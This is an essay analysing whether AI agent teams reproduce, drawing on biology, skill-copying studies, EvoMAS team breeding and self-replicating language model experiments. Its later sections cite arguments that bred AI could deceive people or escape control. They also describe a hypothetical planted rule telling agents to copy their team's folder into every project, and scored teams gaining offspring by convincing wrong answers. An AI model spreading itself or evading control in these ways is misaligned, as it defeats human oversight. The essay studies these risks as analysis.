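| (b) One becomes a standing team | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| (c) The whole group divides | 6 | 10 | 2 | 2, but the original is gone |

Offspring counts can mislead when one compares (b) with (c), because both leave two teams where there had been one. A single team would become 1,024 after ten months if every team survived and produced one standing team each month, or if every team divided in two each month. Anyone using offspring counts to compare how fast two designs are spreading therefore also needs to know whether the parents are still running.

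## Copying by another developer

Developers who have never met also copy one another's agent teams. They find a folder on GitHub or in an online marketplace and copy from it into their own projects. Because they usually take only part of a team and rarely record where they got it, it is hard to tell which team is the parent, or whether the new team has one.

### What strangers take

Researchers know most about the copying of skills. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. The invoice team's tester, for example, might have a skill for checking that invoices print correctly. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) reports 2,193,119 cases of a GitHub repository acquiring a skill in the format's first ten months.

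Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, searched for copies among 137,470 skills from one marketplace. Their program compares the descriptions, instructions and code of two skills separately, because a copier may rewrite one of these and leave the others alone. It then combines the results into a probability that the skills are clones. Exact duplicates made up 14.6% of the skills, but 66.8% closely resembled at least one other. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. A looser setting for what counts as a match raised the 66.8% to 89%. At the stricter setting, about 98% of matches were correct on a test set of known pairs. Some accounts collect and republish other people's skills, but even without the ten largest accounts, 56.1% of skills had a match.

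Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, collected 23,199 skills from 5,876 GitHub projects and compared their texts with skills of the same name on skills.sh, a public registry. They found 3,709 matches (16%), and 70.3% of these were nearly word for word. They checked 30 of the weakest matches by hand and judged 28 to be real copies. The method misses skills that the copier renamed, so the true share is probably higher.

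People copy other configuration files too. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) found that 10.1% of agent configuration files in a sample of public repositories were exact duplicates across independent repositories, and that 75.5% of the matching pairs were between different organisations. The general instructions that agents load in every session are more often original, probably because most of them include facts specific to one project. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) examined the instructions of 5,998 popular projects. Only 1.0% were nearly identical to another owner's, and 3.4% shared a paragraph with those of at least two other owners.

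Galster and colleagues found that few public repositories define specialised agents, so whole teams are harder to find. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) reports that none of those few repositories had saved agent memories, so a stranger who copied the agents would have got their roles but no memories of earlier work.

### Which copy came from which

If two developers have almost the same tester page, either could have copied it from the other, both could have copied it from someone else, or the same tool could have written it for both. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe their matches as evidence of similarity, not of descent, and say they may include skills that people developed separately. Zarzycki found that about half of the instruction files that share a paragraph with files from several other owners also contain text from a generator or a software tool. Next.js,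 a web-development tool, had inserted the same block into 44 of them, so those projects got that block from a common source rather than from one another.

Sometimes a copy contains evidence of its origin. Zhu and colleagues describe a skill for testing website security that another developer had reorganised so thoroughly that none of its 26 code samples remained in the main file. But the header still named the original author, and GitHub had a record of the fork. Some formats for sharing teams try to preserve this evidence. agentteamland, a small tool for installing agent teams, uses a file format called *team json*, in which one field names a parent team and another lists inherited members to leave out. The *Agent Companies Specification*, a format for sharing whole teams, requires every import and export to keep information about authors and licences.

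Gao and colleagues closely examined 188 skills that people had altered when copying them from the registry. In 33 of them, the copier had changed the information about origin and distribution, for example by deleting the licence or the author's name.

Without a record of the copying, dates help identify the source, because a copy can't be older than its original. Seddik used the editing history of every skill file in a large collection to work out when each repository first had each skill. Suppose a developer adds 12 skills at once, ten of which already exist elsewhere, and one older repository has eight of those ten. Seddik's method identifies that repository as the source because it had at least half of them. The method does not identify a source if someone adds fewer than ten skills at once.

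The dates make a big difference. Seddik first ranked repositories without dates, by how many others had the same skills. When Seddik then credited repositories only with skills they had held first, just seven of the original top 20 stayed in the top 20. The other 13 had mostly copied late.

However, dates are much better for ruling out parents than for finding the right one. In 1,534 cases, the program that installed a skill had recorded where it came from. The recorded source had the skill earlier in 99.1% of these cases, but Seddik's method named that source in only 26.7%. The method favours whichever older repository had the most of the copied skills, usually a large catalogue that had collected them from elsewhere. It may still show roughly how skills spread.

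Many copies are copies of copies. Seddik traced a skill called `web-design-guidelines` through 12 generations to 972 repositories. The number of generations is approximate because it depends on uncertain links between copies. Seddik also estimated that removing risky skills from the 100 repositories that others seemed most likely to copy from would have prevented later copies, about a quarter of them indirect.

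Suppose two strangers copy the invoice team's folder, and three more people copy from each of them. The invoice team then has two offspring and six grandchildren. Someone who assumes that all eight people copied the original will wrongly count eight offspring but correctly count eight descendants. A count of descendants is therefore more reliable than a count of offspring when people copy without keeping records.

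Most copied skills are not updated when their source changes. Seddik found that only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of the original. Gao and colleagues tracked 2,462 copied skills for software work and found that 1,295 never changed after adoption, although the original changed in 40.2% of those cases. Most of these copies became separate lines because nobody updated them, not because anyone chose a different direction.

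Some developers change the skills they copy. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) started with 67,264 forks of six popular skill collections. Only 6,516 showed activity more than five minutes after the fork, and further filtering left 1,126 sets of changes to existing skills. The most common change, found in 18.2% of these sets, was to the skill's header, usually to the description that determines when an agent loads the skill. Copiers translated the skill in 11.5% of the sets and adapted it to a different agent tool in another 11.5%. These copiers may not be typical, since 61.6% of the changes came from forks of a single collection.

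### Copying the whole, a part or a description

Suppose the invoice team's developer publishes its folder, and a stranger copies all of it and launches a team. The new team is an offspring of the invoice team for the same reasons as the delivery team, which the original developer launched.

Paperclip's *Export & Import* describes how to copy an agent team, which Paperclip calls a company. The exported package includes each agent's role and instructions, and who reports to whom. It never includes passwords, and the imported agents do not run on a schedule until their new owner turns scheduling on. The new team can therefore inherit the original team's reporting structure as well as its individual roles.

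If other developers copy only the tester page, the tester role may have a thousand descendants while the invoice team has no offspring. But the number of files copied is a poor guide to whether a whole team has reproduced. *Swarm Skills* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes a way to store a team's coordination in a skill, so copying one skill could pass on how the whole team works. Seddik found that repositories copy sets of skills from catalogues far more often than they adopt a single skill, but even a large set is not a team if it has no roles or handover rules.

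Paperclip also lets someone add imported agents to an existing team. If both teams have a tester, the user can choose one of three options:

- `rename` keeps both testers and gives the new one a different name.
- `skip` keeps the existing tester and leaves out the new one.
- `replace` overwrites the existing tester with the new one.

None of these makes a new team. Even replacing every agent is closer to the case of Godfrey-Smith's prions, in which an existing thing takes on a new form. To make a new team from the same pieces, the user would have to import them into a new company and leave the old one unchanged.

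Another developer can also rebuild a team without copying any of its files. skills.sh's *Company Creator* skill helps a model design an agent team by interviewing the user or by starting from a repository or a tweet. Suppose the invoice team's developer writes a post explaining that the tester sends failures straight back to the coder and that all the agents add what they learn to one notes file. A stranger could then give the post to a model, which would write new pages for a similar team.

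This could count as reproduction because the new team inherited one of the old team's arrangements, although the wording came from the model. If the invoice team's tester had reported to the planner, the post would have described that, and the new team would probably have worked that way too. If the post had mentioned only "a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer", there would be much less reason to credit the invoice team, because the model might well have suggested those roles anyway. If the stranger had given the model only the invoice program's code, the new team might fit the program very well without having any parent, because the likeness between the teams would come from their shared task.

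A description of an agent team connects parent and offspring weakly, because it can pass on only the few features it mentions. The offspring's other features have to come from the model, the task or the developer who builds it.

### Whether the copier makes the copy

One objection to all of these cases is that agent teams do not copy themselves. A person chooses the folder, copies it, edits it and launches the result, so that person seems to be the maker and the new team an artifact, like a spider's web. Godfrey-Smith's definition of reproduction might seem to support this objection, because it requires existing individuals of the same kind to play the main causal part, and here a developer carries out most of the steps.

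When another developer copies the invoice team's folder, the developer causes the copying, but the old folder determines most of what the new one contains. If the old folder had been different, the copy would have been different too. Spiders, in contrast, don't make webs by copying older ones, so today's web would probably be the same even if yesterday's had been different.

Copying by another developer can be compared to the way growers propagate plants. Growers have made every Red Delicious tree since the first by grafting wood from an existing tree onto other roots. Without growers, few or none of these trees would exist, but we explain a new tree's apples by the tree the wood came from, not by the grower's skill in design. So even when human help is indispensable, the result need not be an artifact.

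The comparison is limited because the wood is alive and grows with its own cellular machinery, whereas a folder does nothing until someone launches it. The comparison also assumes that a clone can be an offspring, which Janzen disputes.

For most of Pinot meunier's history, nobody knew that its character came from a difference between layers of cells, but growers preserved the combination anyway by taking cuttings. In the same way, a stranger may copy the whole invoice folder for its planner page and never notice the rule that sends failures back to the coder. The new team will still follow that rule, but it is hard to call the rule the stranger's design if they don't know about it.

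Viruses are a closer match to software in one respect. If a retrovirus can be a parent even though the infected cell builds the copies, then a folder need not be able to copy itself to have descendants. But a developer, unlike an infected cell, can assess what they copy and try to improve it.

Developers can reject a folder, but this does little to weaken the comparison, because growers can also reject an apple variety, which then stops spreading. The freedom to rewrite is a more serious problem. A developer who replaces every page and rule in a folder has made a new team, whatever the folder was originally called. A developer who makes lighter changes has made the parts they wrote and only passed on the parts they left alone.

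Developers usually copy skills with little change. Of the 2,462 copied skills that Gao and colleagues followed, developers copied 1,841 almost word for word. They altered the other 621, for example by changing a skill for Android apps to use the same software library as the rest of the project. Whole teams may need more changes than single skills, since their roles and rules have to suit a new workplace. But the skill figures are evidence that human copiers don't usually redesign what they copy.

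### Teams with several parents

An outside developer might take the handover rules from the invoice team, the note-keeping rules from a team that answers customers' emails, and the tester page from a third team. The new team can still be an offspring even though it has several sources. Godfrey-Smith notes that sex tends to make reproduction clear, because a child cannot simply be a continuation of both its parents. Similarly, the new team cannot be a continuation of all three source teams.

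Here the invoice and email teams are both parents, because each passed on rules about how the whole team works. The third team supplied only one member's page, so it is not a parent. If people combine the same sources in other proportions, it may be less clear which teams are parents.

Some animals also contain parts with separate histories. Marmosets usually have twins, and the twins exchange cells in the womb, so each grows up with cells from two fertilised eggs. Biologists call such an animal a chimera, as distinct from a mosaic, which starts out genetically uniform and becomes mixed through mutations in its own cells. Agent teams can become mixed in both ways. A reviewer page that doesn't match the rest of a folder may have come from another team, or an agent may have rewritten it while working.

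Seddik's data suggest that imports matter a lot for skills. Copies that changed were more likely to gain instructions for running commands than to lose them. Owners' own edits added and removed abilities about equally often, so the increase came mainly from replacing the copy with another version of the skill. A difference between a copy and its apparent parent may therefore be a sign of a second ancestor.

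In *Reproduction Expanded* (2016), the philosopher Maureen O'Malley argues that the standard concepts of reproduction come from animals and do not cover many other organisms. Some single-celled organisms spread their ways of reproducing over several generations. Some partnerships between species combine several lines of descent, each of which may reproduce differently. O'Malley asks how such systems align the fitness of their parts, and what this implies for the units that evolve.

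When a lichen spreads by broken-off fragments, the interests of its fungus and algae are aligned, because whatever helps a fragment survive helps both. When the fungus spreads by spores, its success no longer depends on those particular algae. For a merged agent team, what later copiers take shows whether the parts spread together. If 30 of 40 copiers take the whole folder, the combination has descendants, and its handover rules and notes rules spread together. If 38 of the 40 take only the tester page, the merged team is more like the partnership between acacias and ants, because its parts came together once and then spread separately.

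Anyone who finds this bookkeeping hopeless could follow Papale, ignore parents, and record only how common each rule or page is. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, argue against giving up on lineages in this way. Lineages also have a practical use for agent teams. Someone who finds a dangerous instruction in a copied skill needs to know which teams got it from the same place, and can't learn that from how common the instruction is.

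Mixed ancestry also changes what an offspring count means. Suppose 100 teams pair up, each pair supplies the rules for one new team, and the old teams then shut down. Every old team has one offspring, but there are only 50 new teams. If each old team had instead been the only parent of one new team, there would still be 100. Similarly, two human parents need about two children to replace themselves, while a bacterium needs only one surviving descendant. When people often merge teams, an average of one offspring per team can therefore mean that the number of teams is halving.

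## Teams bred or redesigned by an algorithm

Parentage is much easier to establish when an algorithm makes the new teams than when people copy them from strangers. People seldom record what they copied, but a program that breeds teams has to keep records because it chooses each parent by how well earlier configurations performed. Some algorithms, though, only replace one team with another.

### How EvoMAS breeds teams

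Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, describe a system that breeds team configurations for reasoning problems, office work and software repair. Each configuration lists a team's agents and gives each one a model, instructions and tools. It also sets the team's structure, meaning which agents pass their work to which others. EvoMAS handles each task in four steps:

1. It chooses parents from a pool of configurations. The pool starts with teams that people designed, such as a group of debaters with a moderator. A language model, which the researchers call the meta-model, picks a few that suit the task and adapts them to it.
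2. It runs each of these teams on the task. A model scores the results, and EvoMAS subtracts a penalty for the computing each team used.
3. It makes a new configuration. With probability 0.8 this is a mutation. The meta-model reads the log of the best team so far, looks for the main cause of failure, and changes one type of component, which can be the instructions, the models, the tools or the structure. With probability 0.2 it is a crossover of the two best teams. The new team takes its whole structure from one parent, and the meta-model fills each position with an agent from either parent or a mixture of the two.
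4. It runs and scores the new team, then repeats the third step. With the standard starting pool, three rounds worked best. The best configuration then does the task and joins the pool.

Suppose a task starts with one configuration, A, which scores 50. EvoMAS rewrites the tester's instructions, and the result, B, scores 58. Since B is the best so far, EvoMAS mutates it next, giving the reviewer a stronger model, and gets C, which scores 62. Finally, it crosses B with C and gets D, which scores 60. C has the highest score, so it does the task and joins the pool.

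A has one offspring, B has two and C has one. The total is four for only three new teams because D has two parents. B never joined the pool, so anyone who looked only at the pool would mistake C for A's child when it is A's grandchild.

Most offspring disappear in this way. EvoMAS's pool grew from 3 to 22 configurations over 500 software repairs. With three rounds per repair, it could have made 1,500 offspring, but only 19 joined the pool.

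The bred teams did well against the alternatives. These are the percentages of tasks each approach completed correctly:

| Tasks | EvoMAS | EvoAgent, which breeds single agents | Best team designed by people | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems (BBEH) | 58.7 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 37.8 |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 48.9 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 40.1 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.8 | 53.3 | 44.3 | 56.4 |

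EvoMAS had an advantage here because it could choose among three models for each agent, while the other columns show the best result with one model for all agents. When Hu and colleagues restricted EvoMAS to one model, it still beat EvoAgent in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was reasoning problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where EvoAgent scored 48.2 and EvoMAS scored 44.5.

EvoMAS also uses far more computing than one agent. But on software repairs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 79.1%, while a single agent that kept trying until it had used as much computing solved 71.4%. Breeding whole teams therefore seems to produce gains that breeding members or repeating attempts does not.

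### Who the parents are

EvoMAS meets the test for offspring more clearly than most other ways of making teams. It has to run each new configuration before scoring it, so each one becomes a working team with its own conversations, unlike the many forks that nobody launches. The parent remains available as a candidate, so the number of teams can grow. A mutated team gets most of its features from its parent, and those features would have been different if the parent's had been.

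When crossover combines two teams, Hu and colleagues call both of them parents. They compare the agents to genes and the team's structure to a chromosome, which the offspring inherits whole. But the structure is the clearest trait of the whole team, and it comes from only one of the two source teams. As with merged teams, I would count the other as a parent only if it contributed something that belongs to several agents together, such as a solver and a checker whose instructions refer to each other.

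Offspring also inherit from teams that are not their parents. EvoMAS keeps a memory of summaries of what helped on earlier tasks, and gives the meta-model up to three of them at each step. On a smaller set of reasoning problems, EvoMAS scored 40.4 with neither the pool nor the memory carried over between tasks. Carrying over only the pool raised the score to 42.6, only the memory to 43.7, and both to 49.1, so lessons from unrelated teams helped about as much as having successful ancestors.

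A family of teams can change greatly over several steps. Hu and colleagues describe a typical run that turned a debate team of 19 agents with 78 connections into a team of four with five connections. The rules for mutation forbid adding or removing agents, so the meta-model probably makes most of these cuts when it adapts a configuration to a new task. If it replaces nearly everything at that point, the result is more a new design inspired by the debate team than a descendant of it. Each later mutation can change only one type of component, which ensures that the offspring inherits plenty from its parent.

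The agents in the parent team take no part in making the new one. In EvoMAS, the meta-model writes the complete new configuration file, another program starts the agents, and the scoring model rates them. If the new file is invalid, EvoMAS goes back to a parent, and there is no offspring. The parent agents' work affects only whether the surrounding system chooses their configuration again.

### A series of redesigned teams

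The supervisor in *Evolving Agent Teams* also makes one configuration after another to improve performance. But Cao and colleagues say their method has no population and no crossover. When a team finishes or a timer goes off, the supervisor works out what went wrong and designs the next team, with no fixed list of roles to choose from.

The main example, the graphics-chip program, went through more than 100 configurations. The first team was a single agent, which kept abandoning the chip's fastest instructions because they were hard to use. The supervisor added a "Disciplinarian" to block any change that avoided them. The sixth team had one agent working only on a persistent fault while another improved the rest of the program, and the program's speed rose by 44%. After the ninth team solved the main technical problem, the supervisor went back to one agent, which increased the speed by another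 32%.

With the same budget, the evolving team's program ran at 0.74 times the speed of one written by experts, and a single Claude Code agent's program ran at 0.51 times that speed. With a larger budget, the evolving team's program ran at 1.21 times the experts' speed and was faster on 36 of 47 workloads. Cao and colleagues give two figures for a team with four fixed roles, 0.31 and 0.55, both well below 0.74. They ran the main settings only twice and report the better run.

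The team's advantage over a single agent varies on other tasks. In one test, which started from an already fast program for running a language model on a laptop, the team improved the program by about 6% and a single agent improved it by about 5%, each at a cost of $200.

One could describe the series of teams as reproduction, as metamorphosis or as the development of a single team. Reproduction is the least plausible description, mainly because each team replaces the one before, so after 100 configurations there is still one team at work. The pattern is the same as with the invoice team that restarts every Monday, except that here the supervisor changes the design between restarts.

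The teams also do not inherit their organisation in the way Millikan's account of copying requires. The supervisor responds to each team, so a different fifth team would probably have led to a different sixth, but the sixth would not have differed *in the same way*. Often the supervisor does the opposite of what the last team did. For example, the supervisor made the sixth team split its work between two agents because the fifth team could have done so and never did.

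Teams pass some things on to later teams, mostly through the shared files. The supervisor introduced a common document of lessons with the second team, and later teams kept using it. The fourth team made a recommendation that was not in this document, and the next three teams ignored it. What a team learned therefore depended on which files it read, not on its place in the series.

The team's changes resemble metamorphosis in that the agents' conversations end when the supervisor replaces them. But a caterpillar's genes largely fix its change into a butterfly, which happens only once. The supervisor decides each change after seeing the results, and can return to an earlier form, as it did when it went back to a single agent. I think the simplest description is one team that reorganises itself, provided the supervisor and the shared files count as part of it. If they do not, the supervisor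 is making a series of separate teams, as a spider makes webs, and in either case there are no offspring.

That would change if the supervisor started two teams from the same roles, rules and notes, and let them develop separately. The experiments on different tasks are instead more like siblings launched from one template, because they all started from the same supervisor instructions, with no predefined roles.

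### Copying a group or pooling its members

Biologists who breed groups of organisms have to decide how to make the next generation of groups. William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias bred whole ecosystems in 2000. Each ecosystem filled a small container and held thousands of species and millions of individuals, according to Science News' *Lab ecosystems show signs of evolving*. They selected ecosystems for their effects, such as those on plant growth or water acidity, and used the best to start new ones.

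Experimenters have two main ways to start new groups from successful ones. In the propagule method, they take a sample from one successful group and start a new group from it, so each new group has one parent. In the migrant-pool method, they mix the members of all the successful groups and start every new group from the mixture.

Suppose two four-agent teams handle invoices equally well. Every agent in one team writes dates with the day first, and every agent in the other writes the month first. A team that mixes the conventions sends invoices with the wrong due dates. A developer wants 80 new teams based on the original two teams.

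With the propagule method, the developer copies each team's four role pages as a set, 40 times. All 80 new teams are consistent. With the migrant-pool method, the developer pools all eight pages and, for each role in each new team, picks one of that role's two pages at random. Only two of the 16 equally likely combinations are consistent, so about 10 of the 80 teams will work.

Selecting those 10 teams does not solve the problem. About five will use each convention, so if the developer pools their pages again, most of the next teams will be mixed too. Pooling preserves the combination only if all the selected teams happen to share it. The problem grows with team size, and with ten roles only one new team in 512 would be consistent.

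Chang, Vila and Sanchez, in *Engineering complex communities by directed evolution* (2021), call the migrant pool method similar to sexual reproduction and the propagule method similar to asexual reproduction. The comparison is helpful, but a child has two particular parents, whereas every community in a migrant pool contributes to every offspring. If an experimenter pools seven microbial communities and fills 21 tubes from the mixture, each community would have 21 offspring, so offspring counts could not show which of the seven had done best.

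The propagule method also copies living communities imperfectly. *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities* (Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) explains that species grow at different rates, so a new community can end up with a different mixture from its parent. Both methods also tend to make the communities more alike, which leaves little variation for selection to act on.

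Their alternative, disassembly, separates the species in successful communities and then rebuilds those communities from equal numbers of cells of each species. A few of the rebuilt communities gain or lose a species. In simulations of microbes that break down toxins, 50 rounds of disassembly raised the best community's score by 0.22, while the best score fell by 0.03 with propagules and by 0.12 with a migrant pool. In 17 of 50 runs, disassembly found the best of all 32,767 possible combinations of 15 species. But the gain depended on the rebuilding, and the winning communities' scores fell by 0.21 when Vessman and colleagues let them grow for 25 more rounds without it.

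Agent teams avoid some of this trouble because role pages do not multiply inside a folder. The mix of roles stays the same after launch unless the team's rules allow it to change, and copying the configuration restores the same proportions every time. EvoMAS's mutations therefore work like a very accurate propagule method, with one deliberate change per copy. Its crossover falls between the propagule and migrant-pool methods, since the structure stays whole while the agents may come from different teams. EvoTeam is closer to the migrant-pool method because it assembles new teams from a common pool of agents.

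Chang and colleagues simulated 12 procedures that earlier experiments had used to select microbial communities. All 12 improved the average community, but none produced a community as good as the best of the original ones after they had been left alone to stabilize. In a population of bred agent teams, a rising average may likewise only mean that selection has removed the worst teams.

Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison for EvoMAS. The best team in the starting pool scored 42.9 on the smaller set of reasoning problems, and EvoMAS reached 49.1, so breeding did better than choosing the best original team. Most of this advantage disappeared when they added a complicated team to the pool, and EvoMAS reached only 44.1.

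### Selecting teams or selecting members

An algorithm can select whole teams or individual members, and this choice is separate from how it forms new teams. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) simulated teams of robots that foraged for objects. They compared teams of identical robots with mixed teams, and selection of whole teams with selection of single robots. The best combination depended on how much cooperation the task required.

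Selecting whole teams does not guarantee that teams have offspring. An experimenter could give every robot its team's score, copy the robots with the highest scores, and assign the copies to new teams at random. Team performance would determine which robots were copied, but the robots would have the offspring, not the teams. This is the migrant-pool method again, and it could break up a successful pairing as easily as it broke up the date conventions.

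A later study, *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (2014), looked at how many members a new group of digital organisms needs. Digital organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves. The researchers normally founded a new group by copying every member of a successful one, but in a further experiment they started new groups from random samples of 1 to 25 members. Groups that began with one to three members went on to perform a narrower range of tasks, possibly because small samples sometimes consist of the original group's weaker members.

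This is compatible with treating a bottleneck as a mark of reproduction, because a small start preserves the whole if it contains the plan for the whole. A fertilised egg contains the instructions for every kind of cell in the body, while one member of a group may carry only the instructions for its own part. For the invoice team, the page on who hands what to whom is a better starting point than the tester's page, though both are one page long.

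With language models, researchers can now write the plan for a whole team in a form that a program can edit, which was difficult with robots and microbes. EvoAgent still breeds agents one at a time, but EvoMAS breeds the plan, which is the main reason its teams have offspring.

### Breeding and open copying

Hu and colleagues decide which tasks EvoMAS practises on, how it scores teams and how many offspring it makes. In an April 2026 article in the journal PNAS, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels call this kind of arrangement a breeder scenario, because people control reproduction as farmers do with livestock. They argue that breeding AI could be riskier than breeding animals, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news item from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

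Farmers have mostly selected for traits, such as higher milk yield in cows, that do not help an animal control its own breeding. AI developers select for greater cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive people or escape their control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that imperfect control favours the systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They recommend that people keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

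The argument is strongest for systems that can influence their own copying. EvoMAS's teams have little influence over their copying, but they can influence their scores. The scoring model's judgments matched the correct answers 93% of the time on reasoning problems, so a team that produces convincing wrong answers could sometimes leave more offspring than it should. Scoring with the correct answers instead raised EvoMAS's results by 1.5 to 3.4 points, which suggests that scoring errors had a small effect in these tests.

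In an open ecosystem, no breeder decides what reproduces. Public marketplaces and GitHub are closer to this, although each developer still chooses what to copy. Suppose someone adds a line to the invoice team's rules that tells its agents to copy the team's folder into every project they work on. The line would not help the team reproduce under EvoMAS, which does all the copying itself and chooses parents mainly by past performance. Among strangers who do not read the files closely, the line could spread quickly even if the team were no better at invoices.

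Who controls the copying affects what a high offspring count means, though it does not affect parentage. In EvoMAS, a team with many offspring has scored well on the tasks the operators set. In an open marketplace, a team may have many offspring because of a clear description, a famous author or a line in its rules that nobody noticed.

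## Whether an agent team is a collective reproducer or a scaffolded one

Developers, strangers and breeding programs copy agent teams in different ways, but every team needs a model on someone's computer and software to run its agents. A bee colony also needs things from its surroundings, such as flowers and a dry place to nest, but nobody has to assemble it. So it may have been a mistake to compare agent teams with colonies and animals at all.

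### The literal argument

According to *Individuals*, a collective reproducer consists of simple reproducers, or of smaller collectives made up of them. An agent is not a simple reproducer, because it cannot create another agent by itself. When the invoice team's planner needs a helper, it can only write a request. The software around it opens the new conversation, and the provider's servers run the model for both agents. A team of agents is therefore not a collective reproducer.

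The argument is valid, and it describes today's agents accurately. But its conclusion doesn't rule out that a team can have offspring, because viruses and genes have offspring without being collective reproducers. The closest biological parallel may be the chromosome, a long strand of DNA that carries many genes. *Individuals* counts chromosomes as scaffolded reproducers because the cell copies them. The genes on a chromosome also need the cell to copy them, so neither the chromosome nor its genes have their own reproductive machinery. Yet a new chromosome has a parent, and it inherits the order of its genes, which no single gene has.

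An agent team could likewise be a scaffolded reproducer with many parts and still have offspring. The argument is a stronger objection to using the three marks (the bottleneck, the germ line and integration), because Godfrey-Smith offers them only for collectives.

### What a language model can copy by itself

Agents might not always lack reproductive machinery. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, asked whether a single model can reproduce and pass on variations to its offspring. He compares five ways it might do so. (A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned.)

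| How the model reproduces | What the new model inherits | Cost of one copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its file of weights | All the weights, exactly | Copying a file | Works, but cannot evolve because the copies never vary |
| Writes a program that trains a new model | The text of the program | Training a small model | Evolves |
| Copies its weights with random changes | The changed weights | Copying a file | Populations died out, stopped changing or improved only a little |
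| Teaches a new model from its own output | The program and part of the parent's knowledge | Days of computing | The program survives almost intact, but much of the knowledge is lost |
| Copies its weights, then trains the copy on inherited texts | The weights and the texts | One extra round of training | Not tested |

The second way is the most like biological reproduction. The parent model writes a program about a page long. The surrounding software, which Hintze calls the box, runs it to train a new model on the program's own text. The box then prompts the new model to write the text out again, and any mistakes become mutations.

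Hintze followed one line of these models for three generations. In each generation, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation in the others broke the program. He then added comments that the program ignores. In one model, the word "ever" in a comment changed to "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change.

He also let a population of 100 poor copiers compete for a fixed amount of computing. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. An earlier version of the experiment had chosen parents by how little computing their training used. A mutant that barely trained its model became the parent in 99 of 100 cases, but none of its offspring could reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation. A team's folder could fail in the same way if thousands of people launched teams from it but a fault in the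 copies stopped anyone from launching another.

These models contribute more to their own reproduction than agents in a team do. The parent's program sets up the training, its weights produce the text, and the box never determines what an offspring will be like. Hintze uses this last point to distinguish the experiment from a genetic algorithm, in which an outside program copies and changes the candidates. EvoMAS is like a genetic algorithm in this respect, because its meta-model writes every new configuration.

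The models in these experiments were also tiny, with at most about 1.2 million weights. Hintze then had a real model with 600 million weights teach a copy of itself. After about two days on a high-end chip, the copy had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. An agent with access to its model's file could copy the file instead, but most agents run on a provider's servers and don't have that access.

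Hintze answers the complaint that such models depend on outside machinery by pointing out that no organism reproduces without outside help. Humans need a mate and amino acids that their bodies cannot make. This is a good answer to the claim that a team cannot have offspring because it needs help, but a weaker answer to the literal argument, because a cell needs no outside machinery to divide. Hintze compares the models to viruses, because the box runs, trains and prompts them much as a host cell does the work for a virus. So even the most self-reliant models in these experiments are scaffolded reproducers.

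The untested fifth way, which Hintze calls Lamarckian, is the closest to how agent teams already change. A copied invoice team likewise inherits what the old team wrote in its notes file, but this takes almost no resources and leaves the model unchanged.

### Whether "scaffolded collective" makes sense

The main reason to resist the literal argument is that the three kinds of reproducer have no sharp boundaries between them. In a 2015 paper, Godfrey-Smith analysed one way cells with mitochondria may have originated as a series of transitions between the three kinds. If a lineage can change kind in steps, some things must be partly one kind and partly another.

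Mitochondria are an intermediate case because they once had their own reproductive machinery and lost most of it. Agents have never had any, so the comparison is only weak support for treating agent teams as intermediate too.

A better defence of a middle answer is that "scaffolded" describes where something's reproductive machinery is, while "collective" describes what it consists of. Godfrey-Smith puts both in one list, which works well for most living things, but a chromosome is made of reproducing parts and also depends on outside machinery to reproduce.

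Dennett's thought experiment about a baby called Hal shows that a collective can have parents even when outside machinery connects the generations. A computer reads the genomes of a couple, Herb and Alice, and shuffles and combines them as sexual reproduction would. A laboratory builds DNA with that sequence and places it in a human egg, which becomes Hal. Godfrey-Smith accepted that Hal is the offspring of Herb and Alice, and compared the case to retroviruses. A few days later, the biologist Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a genome made in the laboratory. Godfrey-Smith called it a real-life Hal, but noted that it had "a formal parent and a material parent". When an agent team is copied, the old team is the formal parent, and the computing resources come from elsewhere.

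Hal depends less on outside help than an agent team does, because Hal's cells divide by themselves after conception, whereas outside software has to start every agent in a team. So a scaffolded collective here is a whole that passes on its arrangement of parts while outside machinery copies both the whole and the parts. The category is coherent as long as no one takes it to mean a collective reproducer in Godfrey-Smith's strict sense.

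The word "collective" is worth keeping because agent teams, unlike viruses, can gain members. When a team gains eight new coders, we have to ask whether it has had offspring or only grown, regardless of what machinery made the coders. This question doesn't arise for a virus particle, which doesn't grow. The three marks are meant to answer such questions, so it is reasonable to try them on teams.

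A team is a looser collective than a chromosome, though. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* classifies collectives by whether their parts can still leave. A gene can rarely leave its chromosome, but anyone can copy the tester's page into another team, where it may do very well.

### Scoring the six ways of making a team

The table shows how each way of making a team scores on the scale in *Individuals*, from 0 (low) to 1 (high). The last row describes EvoMAS, and the other rows use the invoice team as the example.

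| Origin of the new team | Bottleneck | Germ line | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| File fork, once launched | 1: it starts from a few pages of text | 1/2: only the folder passes on, but any agent can write in its notes file | 1/2: the roles depend on one another, but any agent could take over another's role |
| Fork of the planner's session | 1/2: a single agent starts it, but with a month of conversation | 0: what passes on is an ordinary working conversation | 0: the planner has no colleagues yet |
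| Template launch | 1: it starts from one short file | 1: only the template can start teams, and running teams cannot change it | 1/2: same design as the file fork |
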